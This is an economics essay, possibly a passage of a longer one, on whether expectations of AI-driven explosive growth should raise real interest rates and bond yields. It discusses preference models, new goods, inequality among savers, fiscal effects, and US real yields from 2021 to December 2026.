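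Wachter and Wachter provide a useful check because they use recursive preferences and start from different data. They begin with investment by five large American technology firms, which spent $155 billion in 2022 and expected to spend about $755 billion in 2026. They calculate that a boom must multiply productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7 to justify such spending. They infer from share prices that each year after 2030 has a 4 percent chance of bringing another boom of this size. These estimates imply long-run average growth of about 7 percent a year.

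The safe rate rises very little despite the fast growth. The results below are for an economy in which AI accounts for all output and each boom immediately raises consumption by 93 percent. The attitude to timing is equivalent to a γ of 1 in every row.

| Risk aversion | Safe rate without AI booms | Safe rate with AI booms | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.90% | 5.85% | 1.95 points |
| 2 | 3.77% | 4.79% | 1.02 points |
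| 3 | 3.63% | 4.16% | 0.53 points |

If a boom has a 4 percent chance of starting each year, the standard model limits the rise in the safe rate to 4.1 points. When risk aversion is 1, the two kinds of preferences are identical, and the rise would approach that limit with larger booms. The rise in the table is about half the limit because a single boom less than doubles consumption, so a dollar keeps about half its value.

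With risk aversion above 1, making the boom larger eventually makes the rise in the safe rate smaller. Under the model's formula, the rise shrinks towards zero as the boom grows without limit. At a risk aversion of 3, no boom could raise the rate by more than about 0.6 points, and a boom that raised consumption by half would raise it by that much.

This happens because a year without a boom leaves the household with worse prospects than it expected, and under these preferences an extra dollar is then worth more. In the standard model, the futures without a boom contribute 1 − p of the old bond price. Here, as the boom grows, the value of a dollar in those futures increases by a factor that approaches 1/(1 − p). This offsets the factor of 1 − p, so the bond's price approaches its old level.

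If most investors think this way, the possibility of an enormous boom could barely affect yields. The possibility of extinction would still raise them, since Chow and colleagues note that recursive preferences don't alter its effect, so the two outcomes would no longer affect yields in similar ways. How much weight to give this result depends on whether people dislike risk more than they dislike uneven consumption, and by how much. We can't determine that from the historical regressions of yields on expected growth, because they contain almost no information about a small chance of an enormous change.

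## Would extra consumption still be valuable after explosive growth?

Explosive growth raises yields in the standard model only because people value an extra dollar less when they are richer. Chow and colleagues accept this, and write that what matters is whether AI lowers marginal utility, "rather than growth rates per se". They concede that it might not, because AI could bring new goods that people badly want, or people could care mainly about how their consumption compares with everyone else's. γ itself could also change as people become very rich.

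Yields would not respond to growth if marginal utility never fell. If it fell for a while and then levelled off, much of the effect would remain, especially when the boom is only a possibility. With a 20 percent chance of a boom, the 30-year yield would rise by about 0.60 percentage points if marginal utility stopped falling once consumption was ten times today's, compared with 0.74 points if it never stopped.

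### New goods

In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagines a society whose only consumption good is horses. A family gains a lot from its first few horses and almost nothing from its thousandth. Trammell thinks a middle-class American today is better off than someone with any number of horses and nothing else. If so, growth that only adds horses soon stops being worth much, but growth that brings new products, such as medicine and smartphones, gives people new reasons to want money.

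His model spreads spending evenly over all the products that exist, and marginal utility depends on consumption per product. If consumption doubles while the range of products stays the same, people have twice as much of everything and value an extra dollar less. If the range doubles too, they value it as much as before. With n for the annual growth of the product range, the Ramsey rule becomes

r = ρ + γ(g − n)

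Only truly different products count towards n. A loaf twice the size of the old one does not, since anyone could already buy two loaves. Most growth models with new products treat them as substitutes for old ones, so enough horses could always make up for having no smartphone, but in Trammell's model no quantity of horses could.

The formula also changes how to interpret a historical slope. Suppose ρ is 1 percent, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and the product range grows by 1.5 percent. If the true γ is 2, the real rate is 2 percent. An economist who ignored new products would attribute the one percentage point above ρ to 2 percent consumption growth and conclude that γ is 0.5, close to Chow and colleagues' average slope of 0.53. So past slopes may already be low because past growth brought new goods. If so, new goods justify lowering the slope again only if they make up a larger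 share of AI growth than of past growth.

In this example, new products account for three-quarters of growth. If that share stayed the same when growth rose to 30 percent, a boom that was certain to happen and lasted the bond's whole life would add 14 points to the yield. If the share rose to nine-tenths, the boom would add 5 points. For the yield not to rise at all, the product range would have to grow by 29.5 percent a year. After twenty years it would be about 365 times as wide, which is a lot of different products for people to use in the same 24-hour day.

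With only a 20 percent chance of a boom starting in year 10, the 30-year yield would rise by 0.69 percentage points if the share of new products stayed at three-quarters, and by 0.45 points if it rose to nine-tenths. Growth that comes partly from new products would therefore still raise yields, but by less.

A new good can also greatly improve people's lives without making them want more money. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, give the example of Nathan Rothschild, who died of an infection in 1836 despite his great wealth. A modern antibiotic might have saved him, but it would have cost him little, and after buying it his next thousand pounds would have been worth no more to him than before. New goods keep marginal utility high only if people want to keep spending more on them.

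Longer life is a better candidate for keeping extra consumption valuable, because people might have to pay for each extra year and would also need money to live on. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* says that new goods have so far "significantly mitigated but not overturned" the fall in marginal utility. The commenter expected the same of an AI boom, but agreed that longer lifespans could be an exception, depending on what the extra years cost.

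In the Future of Life Institute interview *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, Halperin called this objection one of the two or three best arguments against his thesis. He replied that growth and real rates have moved together in the past even though growth was also bringing new goods then, and that people in an AI boom would be rich enough to buy the new goods without having saved for them. The second reply works if the goods are cheap relative to people's new incomes, but it works less well for something like life extension, where people might always want to buy more.

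### Better goods at the same price

Nicholas Decker made a bolder version of the argument in January 2025, in a passage published on the economics blog Marginal Revolution as *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* Economic growth, he wrote, "is not really one thing". It lets people buy more of what they already have, but it also expands the range of things they can consume. If goods became much better while their prices stayed the same, a dollar would buy more satisfaction in the future than it does now. People would then save more, so the approach of powerful AI could lower interest rates.

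Whether this follows depends on γ. Suppose every product becomes twice as good at the same price, which is worth exactly as much as having twice the quantity. Each dollar then buys twice as much, but people are also twice as rich, so they value extra consumption less. If γ is 1, the two effects cancel and a future dollar is worth the same as before. It is worth more only if γ is below 1, and half as much if γ is 2. So Decker's conclusion requires either a low γ or improvements that no quantity of the old goods could match, as in Trammell's model.

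The same arithmetic applies if official statistics miss the improvements. If the official price index overlooks 10 points of quality improvement each year, official inflation is 10 points too high and official growth is 10 points too low. Inflation-linked bonds then compensate holders for inflation that didn't happen, so holders accept a lower official yield. If γ is 1, the yield still matches what the Ramsey rule predicts from official growth. If γ is 0.53, the yield is 4.7 points below that prediction, and if γ is 2, it is 10 points above.

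Trammell thinks correcting the price index would not be enough anyway. The usual method is to estimate how much extra income would make up for not having a new product, then convert that amount into a price. But if no number of horses could make up for not having a smartphone, no amount of income would be enough, and no single measure of consumption can cover both a society with smartphones and one without them.

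### Keeping up with other people

People have what economists call an external habit if they judge their own consumption against other people's. Trammell cites a 1994 model by Jordi Galí called "Keeping up with the Joneses". Someone who suddenly became three times richer today might have little use for another dollar. But if she expects to be three times richer in 40 years, she also expects her neighbours to be, and may still want the dollar to compete with them.

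Chow and colleagues concede that in the extreme case where people cared only about the difference between their own consumption and the average, a boom that raised everyone's consumption equally would leave marginal utility, and therefore real interest rates, unchanged. The risk of extinction would still raise real rates, so high rates would suggest that people feared AI rather than expected a boom. In the standard model, either could raise rates, and the two are hard to tell apart.

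The extreme case depends on people comparing their consumption in dollars. An extra $1,000 then puts someone $1,000 further ahead, whether the neighbours each consume $50,000 a year or $5 million. But people may compare themselves in proportion instead, and then $1,000 is 2 percent of a neighbour's consumption in the first case and 0.02 percent in the second. If everyone became a hundred times richer, a dollar would buy a hundredth as much status. Marginal utility would fall by the same factor as average consumption rose, and the slope would be 1, whatever the value of γ. A shared boom would then not make anyone feel better off, but it would raise interest rates as much as in the textbook example.

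Chow and colleagues add that rapid growth would still raise real rates if people cared even partly about their own consumption, and not only about how it compares with others'. How much depends on how people combine the two concerns. Suppose people subtract 90 percent of average consumption from their own and value what is left. When everyone's consumption rises tenfold, what is left rises tenfold too, so the slope is still γ.

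The effect is much smaller if people value their own consumption and their dollar lead over others separately. Suppose each accounts for half of what an extra dollar is worth today, and that γ is 1 for the part that depends on their own consumption. Growth can reduce that part to nothing but doesn't affect the other half, so a dollar never loses more than half its value. Growth could then add at most 2.3 points to a 30-year yield, even if an enormous boom were certain. A 20 percent chance of a boom in year 10 would raise the yield by 0.24 points.

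There is some evidence that other people's consumption matters. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues point out in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* that not using a popular product can leave people worse off. Staying off social media can mean exclusion, and not owning luxury brands can signal low status. They developed a way to measure this effect and applied it to TikTok and Instagram. But studies of two apps can't establish how such comparisons affect the value of money in general, or whether people make them in dollars or in proportion, and a bond investor would need to know both.

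### If marginal utility levels off

γ may also depend on how rich people are. It could be high near subsistence, where a small loss is a disaster, and lower once people are comfortable. Suppose people need $1,000 a year to survive and γ is 1 for whatever they consume above that. Someone who consumes $2,000 a year then behaves as if γ were 2, and someone who consumes $20,000 behaves as if it were about 1.05. In this example, γ stays above 1 however rich people get, so growth always has a substantial effect on yields.

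A much harder case for the AI argument is one in which γ eventually falls to zero. Suppose γ is 1 until consumption reaches ten times today's level and zero after that. An extra dollar is then never worth less than a tenth of what it is worth now. Over 30 years, growth can add at most

ln(10) / 30 ≈ 7.7 percentage points

to the yield, however fast it is. Two of those points would come from ordinary growth of 2 percent a year.

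The table below uses the same boom as before, in which growth jumps from 2 to 30 percent in year 10. Without the boom, the 30-year yield is 3 percent in every row.

| Consumption at which marginal utility stops falling | 30-year yield if the boom is certain | Rise in yield from a 20% chance of the boom |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 3.3% | 0.06 points |
| 5 times | 6.4% | 0.45 points |
| 10 times | 8.7% | 0.60 points |
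| 100 times | 16.4% | 0.73 points |
| It never stops | 21.7% | 0.74 points |

If the boom is certain, levelling off at ten times today's consumption cuts the yield from 21.7 to 8.7 percent. If the boom has only a 20 percent chance, the yield still rises by four-fifths as much as it would without the levelling off. A dollar that has lost most of its value in the boom already contributes little to the bond's price, so losing the rest would hardly matter. The rise would be 0.66 points instead of 0.60 if consumption stayed flat without the boom, because the two futures would differ more.

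Levelling off matters even less for shorter bonds. If the boom starts in year 5, consumption is only about five times today's level when a ten-year bond matures, so levelling off that starts at ten times today's level has no effect on the bond's yield.

The first row is the most serious challenge to the AI argument. If marginal utility stopped falling once consumption had doubled, even a boom that was certain to happen would add only about 0.3 percentage points to the yield. But with ordinary growth of 2 percent a year, consumption would reach that level in 35 years, soon enough to affect ordinary saving plans too.

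Marginal utility might instead fall faster as people get close to having all they want. Trammell and Jones note that nobody gets unlimited satisfaction from unlimited apples or iPhones in a day, and suggest that extra spending may be worth almost nothing to Bill Gates or Jeff Bezos. If γ rose from 1 to 3 once consumption passed ten times today's level, and a boom were certain, the yield would be almost 48 percent. With a 20 percent chance of a boom, the yield would still rise by 0.74 points, the most it can rise at that probability.

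The example of Gates and Bezos suggests that marginal utility keeps falling when one person gets richer in a world that otherwise stays the same. It's weaker evidence about a boom, in which new products would appear and everyone else would get richer too.

### Could past data reveal the change?

Past data can't directly show what happens at ten times today's consumption, because reaching that level would take about 115 years at 2 percent growth. They might still show whether new goods kept marginal utility high while consumption grew at its usual pace.

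Trammell and Jones infer changes in marginal utility from American interest rates. They use the Treasury bill rate plus one percentage point, because investors accept a lower return on bills for their convenience. After inflation, this rate averaged 0.9 percent a year from 1940 to 2024. If impatience is 1 percent a year, this implies that the marginal utility of an inflation-adjusted dollar rose by 0.1 percent a year. Consumption grew by about 2 percent a year over the same period, so with γ at 1 and no new goods, the marginal utility of a dollar should have fallen by more than 80 percent in total.

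This result strongly supports the new-goods argument only if interest rates reflect marginal utility, which is the point in dispute. The average also includes the 1940s, when war finance and regulation held rates down and the real rate was −3.9 percent. In the same calculation for the years since 1980, marginal utility falls by 0.9 percent a year.

The choice of interest rate matters even more. Trammell and Jones combine their estimates with the value of a statistical life, a measure of how much people will pay to reduce their risk of dying, and conclude that lifetime utility in America may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, compared with roughly a doubling in a conventional calculation. But if the correct interest rate is four percentage points above the Treasury bill rate, they find that lifetime utility fell by more than half. The marginal utility of a dollar would then have fallen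 by 2.9 percent a year, faster than if γ were 1 and there were no new goods.

Studies of what new products are worth to consumers have found large benefits. In *The Digital Welfare of Nations*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues used choice experiments with nearly 40,000 people in 13 countries to estimate that ten popular digital goods provide over $2.5 trillion of benefits a year. But many of these goods are free, so they give people no reason to want more money. What matters for interest rates is the value of the next dollar, and a product's total benefit is a poor guide to that.

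Even the total is hard to measure. In *Estimating the Benefits of New Products*, Diewert and Feenstra compared two standard models of demand using sales data on frozen juice. One model's estimate of the gains from new products was about five times the other's. The uncertainty is greater over longer periods. *New Goods and the Transition to a New Economy* estimates that American economic welfare grew by between 1.5 and 10 percent a year from 1800 to 2000, depending on the measure.

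There is better evidence that new products follow rising incomes. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* quotes research by Xavier Jaravel on American shops between 2004 and 2013. As demand from richer households grew, firms introduced more products for them, and competition held down the prices of existing ones. Inflation was 0.65 percentage points a year lower for households earning more than $100,000 than for those earning less than $30,000. If an AI boom made most people rich, firms would have a strong incentive to invent things for them to buy. However, many new shop products are probably closer to Trammell's bigger loaf than to a smartphone.

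Halperin told the Future of Life Institute that he knew of no definitive study of how much past growth came from new kinds of goods rather than more of the old ones. He finds it plausible that AI would favour new kinds, and he told the Mercatus Center in March 2026 that he was optimistic about medical progress and "all sorts of new consumer goods". He still expects explosive growth to raise interest rates a lot. Without an estimate of the role new goods played in past growth, it is hard to say how far AI would have to depart from the historical pattern for him to be wrong.

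## Could AI lower safe rates while output soars?

AI could lower safe rates if the people who buy safe bonds expect it to take their jobs while the gains go to others. An extra dollar in the future would then matter more to them, so they would accept a lower yield to have it. Doubling the growth rate wouldn't change this, because none of the extra growth would reach them. The standard argument that growth raises rates relies on the assumption that a boom makes the typical saver richer, so that an extra dollar matters less to her.

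In the standard model, a 20 percent chance of a boom adds 0.74 percentage points to a 30-year yield. Suppose a worker expects the same boom to leave her with half of what she would otherwise consume when the bond matures. With γ at 1, the bond's dollar is worth twice as much to her in that future, so she values the bond at

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2

times its old price. If all bond buyers were like her, the yield would fall by 0.61 points, or by 1.6 points with γ at 2. Unlike the rise in the standard model, this fall has no ceiling, since the poorer she expects to be, the more a safe dollar is worth to her.

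### Workers who can't buy shares

In Caleb Maresca's 2026 model, AI automates most human labour, and some households live on their wages and cannot invest in risky capital. Shares in AI companies would protect these workers well, because the shares should pay off if their wages disappear. Since they can't buy shares, they have to save in safe assets. In a passage that appears in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*, Maresca writes that they save more "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power", and that this extra saving drives the safe rate down.

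According to the abstract on Marginal Revolution, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year while the safe rate falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return investors expect from shares over a safe asset, widens from 6 percent to over 20 percent. Bond yields fall only slightly at every maturity, even if businesses adopt AI very quickly. If Maresca is right, yields would look much the same whether or not investors expected the boom.

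The Ramsey rule explains the workers' side of this result. With ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1, it gives a safe rate of zero for someone who expects her consumption to fall by 1 percent a year. It is harder to explain why capital owners don't borrow from the workers at almost no interest and buy more capital, if shares return over 20 percent on average.

If capital carried no risk, its owners would borrow from workers until the safe rate rose to the return on capital, and workers would share in the boom through the interest they earned. As long as everyone had the same ρ and γ, everyone's consumption would grow at the same pace, and the Ramsey rule would hold for the economy as a whole, however unequal it was. Inequality can therefore lower the safe rate only if owners are also unable or afraid to borrow as much as they want.

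A rough calculation shows how risky capital would have to be to frighten them. Take an owner with a γ of 4 whose consumption grows by an average of 11 percent a year. If growth follows a bell curve, a safe rate of zero requires a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points, compared with 2 points for ordinary consumption growth:

0.01 + 4 × 0.11 − ½ × 4² × 0.237² ≈ 0

If share prices moved in step with the owner's consumption, the equity premium would be about 22 percent, which fits Maresca's result. These inputs are illustrative, though, and not his. The owner's consumption would fall by 12 percent or more in about one year out of six. That is a lot of risk for people getting rich so quickly, but debt would add to it, because owners would owe workers a fixed sum even in bad years. Such extreme risk would be unnecessary if borrowing were limited.

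The bond fund manager PIMCO thinks a milder version of this could happen during the transition to AI. Households worried about losing their jobs might save more and want safe assets, which would lower the natural rate even if AI eventually raised growth. PIMCO contrasts this with the late 1990s, when new technology mostly made workers more productive and incomes rose widely.

### Competing to own AI

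Fear of automation raises interest rates in an earlier model by the same economist. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes all households are identical and can buy capital. At an uncertain date, AI replaces human labour completely and productivity growth jumps from 1.8 to 30 percent a year. The wages people used to earn then go to whoever controls the AI doing their jobs, and each household's share depends on how much capital it owns when the AI arrives. In the baseline, a household with 10 percent more capital than the others gets 10 percent more AI labour.

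Capital therefore provides its usual return plus a claim on everyone's future wages, while a bond pays only interest. At ordinary interest rates, every household would want to borrow to buy capital and nobody would want to lend, so the interest rate has to rise until it compensates lenders for giving up the claim on AI labour.

The table shows interest rates in the model's first year. Maresca ran the model with two forecasts of when the AI will arrive. One is based on Cotra's estimates and the other on Metaculus, a forecasting website whose users gave a higher probability than Cotra to its arriving in the next few years.

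| How AI labour depends on capital | 1-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Cotra | 1-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone | 3.05% | 7.21% | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| In proportion to capital | 9.85% | 12.22% | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| 10% more capital brings 46% more AI labour | 10.87% | 13.29% | 18.51% | 15.44% |

The first row includes only the effect of expected growth, as in the model by Chow and colleagues without extinction risk. Growth alone barely changes the one-year rate, but competition for AI labour more than triples it. Fiercer competition than in the baseline adds only one or two percentage points.

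Because the households are identical, they all save the same amount and none becomes richer than the others. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. Saving starts at about 80 percent of output, which he admits is extreme and would probably be lower in a more realistic model. This investment gradually lowers the return on capital, while the interest rate stays high.

The result also depends heavily on the model's rule that capital counts in the competition for AI labour but bonds don't. A household with a million dollars in bonds and no capital gets none. If bonds brought the same claim on AI labour, they would only have to match capital's return, which falls as households save more. Maresca leaves open whether people would gain control of AI through markets or politics, and it is hard to see why political influence would depend on capital but not on bonds. In markets, a bondholder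 could sell her bonds and buy shares in AI companies, but she might be too late if their prices had already jumped.

The two models differ mainly in whether a worker who fears being replaced by AI can buy the capital that would replace her. In the 2025 model she can, so she would rather borrow than lend, but in the 2026 model she can't, so she lends at almost any interest rate. Maresca says the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities", from a safe rate near zero to one of 16 percent.

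Real savers are somewhere in between. Many workers own shares through pension funds, but often not enough to replace their wages. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), which AI agents wrote except for the preface, describes investors who buy AI shares to protect themselves against an AI boom that would reduce their consumption. The protection is incomplete because they can't buy stakes in private AI companies, and their demand makes the listed shares expensive. The more workers can protect themselves this way, the less money they put into safe bonds, and the weaker the case for a near-zero rate.

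### Owners who save more as they get richer

The safe rate could also fall if AI moves income to people who save most of it. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, divides the population into workers, who own nothing and spend their wages, and capitalists, who own everything and value wealth for its own sake. As AI takes over tasks, a larger share of income goes to the capitalists. They get richer and want to save more, so they are willing to hold wealth at a lower return. The long-run interest rate in the model is

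ρ / (1 + θW)

where W is the capitalists' wealth and θ (theta) measures how much they enjoy having it. The rate equals ρ if θ is zero. It is half of ρ once θW reaches 1, and a quarter of ρ once θW reaches 3.

In Caballero's high-capital economy, the interest rate falls and workers receive a smaller share of income, but their wages are higher than before. The model has no separate safe asset, so its interest rate is the return on all wealth. The true safe rate would presumably fall with it. In Maresca's 2026 model, by contrast, stocks earn far more than safe assets.

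However, the rate rises before it falls. The economy reaches its high-capital state only if investors overestimate the returns on AI for a while and invest heavily, and their demand for investment meanwhile pushes the interest rate up. If they discover their mistake too early, the economy returns to its original state. If they have already built enough by then, the capital remains and the lower rate follows.

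The yield on a long bond depends on both phases. If the interest rate were four points above normal for five years and then one point below normal for 25, it would average slightly below normal over the 30 years. If the high-rate phase lasted ten years instead, the average would be two-thirds of a point above normal. Caballero did not fit his model to data, so it provides no estimate of which is more likely.

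This argument is weaker when applied to explosive growth, because output is constant in both of the model's long-run states. The low rate occurs in an economy that has become rich and stopped growing. While the capitalists' consumption is growing, each extra percentage point of growth adds a point to the rate, as in the Ramsey rule with γ at 1, and their desire for wealth has to outweigh this effect for the rate to fall. A saving glut would therefore be more likely after a boom of 30 percent a year than during it.

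Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, reach a similar result through spending. Automation raises what the economy can produce but moves income away from workers, who spend most of what they earn. Total spending may then fall short of what firms could produce, and the natural rate falls. If it falls far enough, the central bank can't cut its own rate below zero to match, and the economy goes into a slump. Fornaro and Wolf suggest employment subsidies as one remedy. But an economy held back by weak spending would not be growing at 30 percent a year, so this is mainly a reason moderate AI progress might not raise rates.

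### Safer government debt

AI growth could also lower Treasury yields without lowering the true safe rate. Kung, Lustig and Paron point out in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that the American government repays its debt out of future taxes, and that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than spending. They use rules of thumb from the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares official budget forecasts. If productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade, revenue falls by $572 billion, but mandatory spending, on programmes such as Social Security and Medicare, falls by only $43 billion. Faster growth has the opposite effect, so bondholders gain from it.

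The article estimates that an extra 0.1 points of annual growth would raise the value of American government debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4 percent. With an extra half a point, the debt would be 124 percent of GDP in 2055 instead of 172 percent. The extra 0.1 points would lower nominal Treasury yields by about 0.7 percentage points according to one part of the article and 1.01 points according to another.

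In Kung and colleagues' calculation, as in the textbook, the real interest rate rises roughly one-for-one with growth in the long run, which cancels about half of the bondholders' gain. They divide the 1.01-point fall into 0.39 points from lower expected inflation, 0.44 points from lower compensation for the risk of holding long bonds, and 0.17 points from the convenience of owning Treasuries, which people value more when there is less government debt. None of these is a change in the reward for postponing consumption. Lower expected inflation would not affect yields on inflation-linked bonds, so real yields would fall by at most about 0.6 points.

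An AI boom that raised growth from 2 to 30 percent would add 280 times as much growth as the 0.1-point example, but it couldn't lower yields by 280 times as much. Once investors no longer worry about the government's finances, the compensation they demand for that risk can't fall much further, while the real rate keeps rising with growth. The fiscal effect would be a small correction if the boom were certain, but if the boom had only a 20 percent chance, safer government debt could cancel most of the 0.74-point rise.

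The fiscal effect is uncertain. The paper warns that Congress might give away the extra revenue, as it did the late-1990s surpluses with the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003. The budget rules also describe ordinary growth, in which rising wages push people into higher tax brackets. If AI moved income from wages to profits and left many workers needing support, revenue might grow more slowly than output, and spending would rise faster than the rules imply.

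The displaced workers in Maresca's 2026 model and the savers in Caballero's would lower the safe rate everywhere, so even a bond from a government with perfect finances would yield less. The fiscal argument would not apply to that bond. If Treasury yields fell because government finances improved, yields should therefore fall less in countries where investors already regard government debt as very safe.

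### Rich investors and shared gains

One reply to Maresca is that workers who own no shares have little wealth, so their views have little effect on bond prices. Suppose a bond's price is the average of what different investors would pay, weighted by their wealth. If people whom the boom would enrich hold nine-tenths of the wealth, and workers whose consumption it would halve hold the other tenth, a 20 percent chance of the boom raises the 30-year yield by 0.58 points with γ at 1, which is most of the 0.74-point rise in the standard model.

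But wealthy investors may want more safe bonds too. In *Wealth Inequality, Labor Market Arrangements and the Secular Decline in the Real Interest Rate*, Donaldson, Kim and Mehra model the effects of growing American inequality. In their model, shareholders' consumption becomes more volatile because they are more exposed to fixed commitments such as debt, and workers' wages become less stable. Both groups want more safe bonds as a precaution, so real rates fall even though the supply of bonds is unchanged. The wealth-weighted reply therefore works only if AI also makes rich investors feel secure.

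Another reply is that growth of 30 percent a year would almost certainly make most people better off. After ten years, output would be almost 14 times as large. If workers now receive 60 percent of it, their share would have to fall below 4.4 percent before they became poorer. Even if it fell to 10 percent, their consumption could be 2.3 times as high as today, a growth rate of almost 9 percent a year. This reply is weaker for smaller booms. At the 11 percent growth in Maresca's model, output would be less than three times as large after ten years, and workers would be worse off once their share fell below 21 percent.

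Wages could still fall in absolute terms. If AI can do every job, few employers will pay a person more than it costs to run the AI instead, and that cost may keep falling. Workers would then depend on what they owned and on what the government gave them. The government could replace their lost wages with a small share of output, since 5 percent of a 14-fold economy would be worth more than all their wages before the boom. But someone saving for retirement today can't be sure that a future government will pay, which gives her a reason to buy safe bonds.

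### Firms' demand for capital

AI also requires a great deal of investment, which has to be financed. Wachter and Wachter calculate that spending by the five largest investors in AI infrastructure was equivalent to 3.3 percent of American private fixed investment in 2022. They expect it to reach about 14 percent in 2026 and 19 percent in 2027. The 2026 spending would equal 2.4 percent of GDP, well above the peak of about 1.5 percent during the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s.

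Many forecasters expect AI to raise real rates. The economist Lukasz Rachel, whose paper Brookings summarises, thinks it could raise the natural rate by perhaps one percentage point over five years, partly because firms would want more capital. Tyler Cowen made a similar prediction in a 2024 newspaper column. Barclays and the Institute of International Finance, a banking association, share this view, according to a Reuters columnist.

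Silicon Continent, an economics newsletter, adds that AI would make today's young workers richer relative to retirees, and that the young save less. That part of the argument depends on workers gaining from AI, which they don't in Maresca's 2026 model.

Demand for capital raises the return on capital, but much of the increase may be a risk premium, which safe bonds don't pay. Very safe companies can borrow almost as cheaply as the government, and their bonds compete with Treasuries for savers' money. But Wachter and Wachter argue that the large technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their spending, so lenders can't treat unlimited borrowing by these firms as safe.

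In Wachter and Wachter's model, with a risk aversion of 3, the safe rate rises by half a percentage point and the equity premium by about three points, so only about a seventh of the rise in the return on shares reaches safe bonds. Wachter and Wachter assume that wages adjust smoothly, so this gap between the return on shares and the safe rate doesn't depend on displaced workers. In Maresca's 2026 model, where workers are displaced, the premium rises by more than 14 points and the safe rate falls. High returns on AI investment are therefore not enough to show that safe rates would rise.

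But the premium would have to be enormous to keep safe rates low during explosive growth. If capital returned 30 percent a year, a safe rate of 3 percent would require a premium of 27 percentage points for as long as the boom lasted. Investors might demand that much while they don't know whether AI will pay off. After several years of steady 30 percent growth, they would have less to fear, and owners would be more eager to borrow. Firms' demand for capital is therefore a stronger reason to expect high safe rates once a boom is established than before it begins.

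### What bond buyers would have to expect

Whether the prospect of a boom raises yields depends on what a dollar would be worth to bond buyers if the boom came. Suppose it would either make a saver so rich that the dollar is worth almost nothing to her, or leave her with half of her normal consumption. If q is the chance of the bad outcome once a boom has come, then yields rise only if

q × 2^γ < 1

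This condition doesn't depend on the speed of the boom or its probability. For yields to rise, the saver must think her chance of losing is below 50 percent if γ is 1, 25 percent if γ is 2, and about 3 percent if γ is 5. A high γ makes predicted yields much higher if everyone is sure to gain, but it also means that a small risk of personal loss can make yields fall.

When a boom is certain, even a small chance of losing out greatly reduces how much it raises yields. With γ at 1, a sure boom in year 10 adds almost 19 percentage points to the 30-year yield if everyone shares in it, but only about 5 if each saver has a 10 percent chance of ending up with half her normal consumption. A 5-point rise would still be obvious, but normal yields would be much weaker evidence against a boom that investors expected to benefit mainly other people.

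Governments could keep the link between growth and safe interest rates positive by credibly promising displaced workers an income. Workers would then have less reason to build up safe savings, which would push yields up. If governments borrowed to fund the income, the extra bonds they sold would also raise yields.

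## What have bond yields shown so far, and what could they hide?

American real yields have risen by about four percentage points since late 2021 but are still far below what near-certain explosive growth should produce. More than half of the rise in the 30-year yield came before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and yields have since tended to fall around the release of major AI models. No one could tell from the 30-year yield of about 3.3 percent in early December 2026 whether it reflected a 20 percent chance of explosive growth or no chance at all.

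### Real yields from 2021 to December 2026

| Date | 10-year real yield | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 | −1.21% (9 November) | −0.42% (December average) |
| End of 2022 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Spring 2026 | 1.97% (3 April) | 2.75% (31 March) |
| 4 August 2026 | 2.40% | 2.96% |
| 2 December 2026 | 2.91% | 3.28% |

The August and December figures are official and come from the Federal Reserve's *H.15 Selected Interest Rates* (2026). The 30-year average for 2021 is also official, from FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). The ten-year yields for 2021 and April 2026 come from an unofficial source, Commodities Chart's *US 10-Year Treasury Real Interest Rates* (2026). Halperin quoted the 2.75 percent figure in his Mercatus Center interview. It is close to the March high of 2.78 percent, which *30Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026* (2026) lists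 for 27 March, and above the official March average of 2.62 percent.

Most of the rise in the 30-year yield came before ChatGPT was released on November 30, 2022. The yield climbed from −0.42 percent in December 2021 to an average of 1.60 percent in November 2022, then rose another 1.1 percentage points over the next three and a half years. Halperin estimates that long-term rates have risen 3 to 4 points since the depths of the pandemic, and thinks the rise probably came from monetary policy and the fight against inflation.

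Yields rose faster again in 2026. The ten-year real yield averaged 2.04 percent in May and 2.64 percent in September, according to ALFRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). The 30-year yield passed 3 percent at the end of July. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) compared ordinary and inflation-linked ten-year bonds and found that most of the rise in yields since February was in real rates rather than expected inflation.

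The housing economist Tom Lawler compared three models that divide ten-year yields into the short-term rates investors expect and a premium for holding a long bond. Expected short-term rates accounted for much of the 2026 rise in all three, according to EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026), though the models differed on the premium. This doesn't show whether AI was responsible, because investors might expect higher short-term rates if they think the Federal Reserve will have to fight inflation or if they think AI will speed up economic growth.

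A Reuters columnist argued in May 2026 that AI was probably a bigger influence on bonds than the oil shock from the conflict with Iran. He cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that firms would invest $7.6 trillion in AI over five years. Investment on that scale could raise yields even if nobody expected explosive growth.

There was an unusual amount of AI news in October and November 2026, but yields did not climb steadily with it. The ten-year real yield was 2.63 percent on 6 November, almost exactly its September average. It jumped to 2.91 percent within a week and reached 2.92 percent on 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). It soon dipped to 2.77 percent, the figure in Lange's *10-Year TIPS Pay 2.77% Above Inflation. Here's How Dividend Stocks Compare* (2026), but was back at 2.91 percent by 2 December. We can't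 attribute the November jump to AI merely because AI was in the news that week. Separating AI's effect from that of unrelated events requires many pieces of AI news, so that the other effects have a chance to cancel out.
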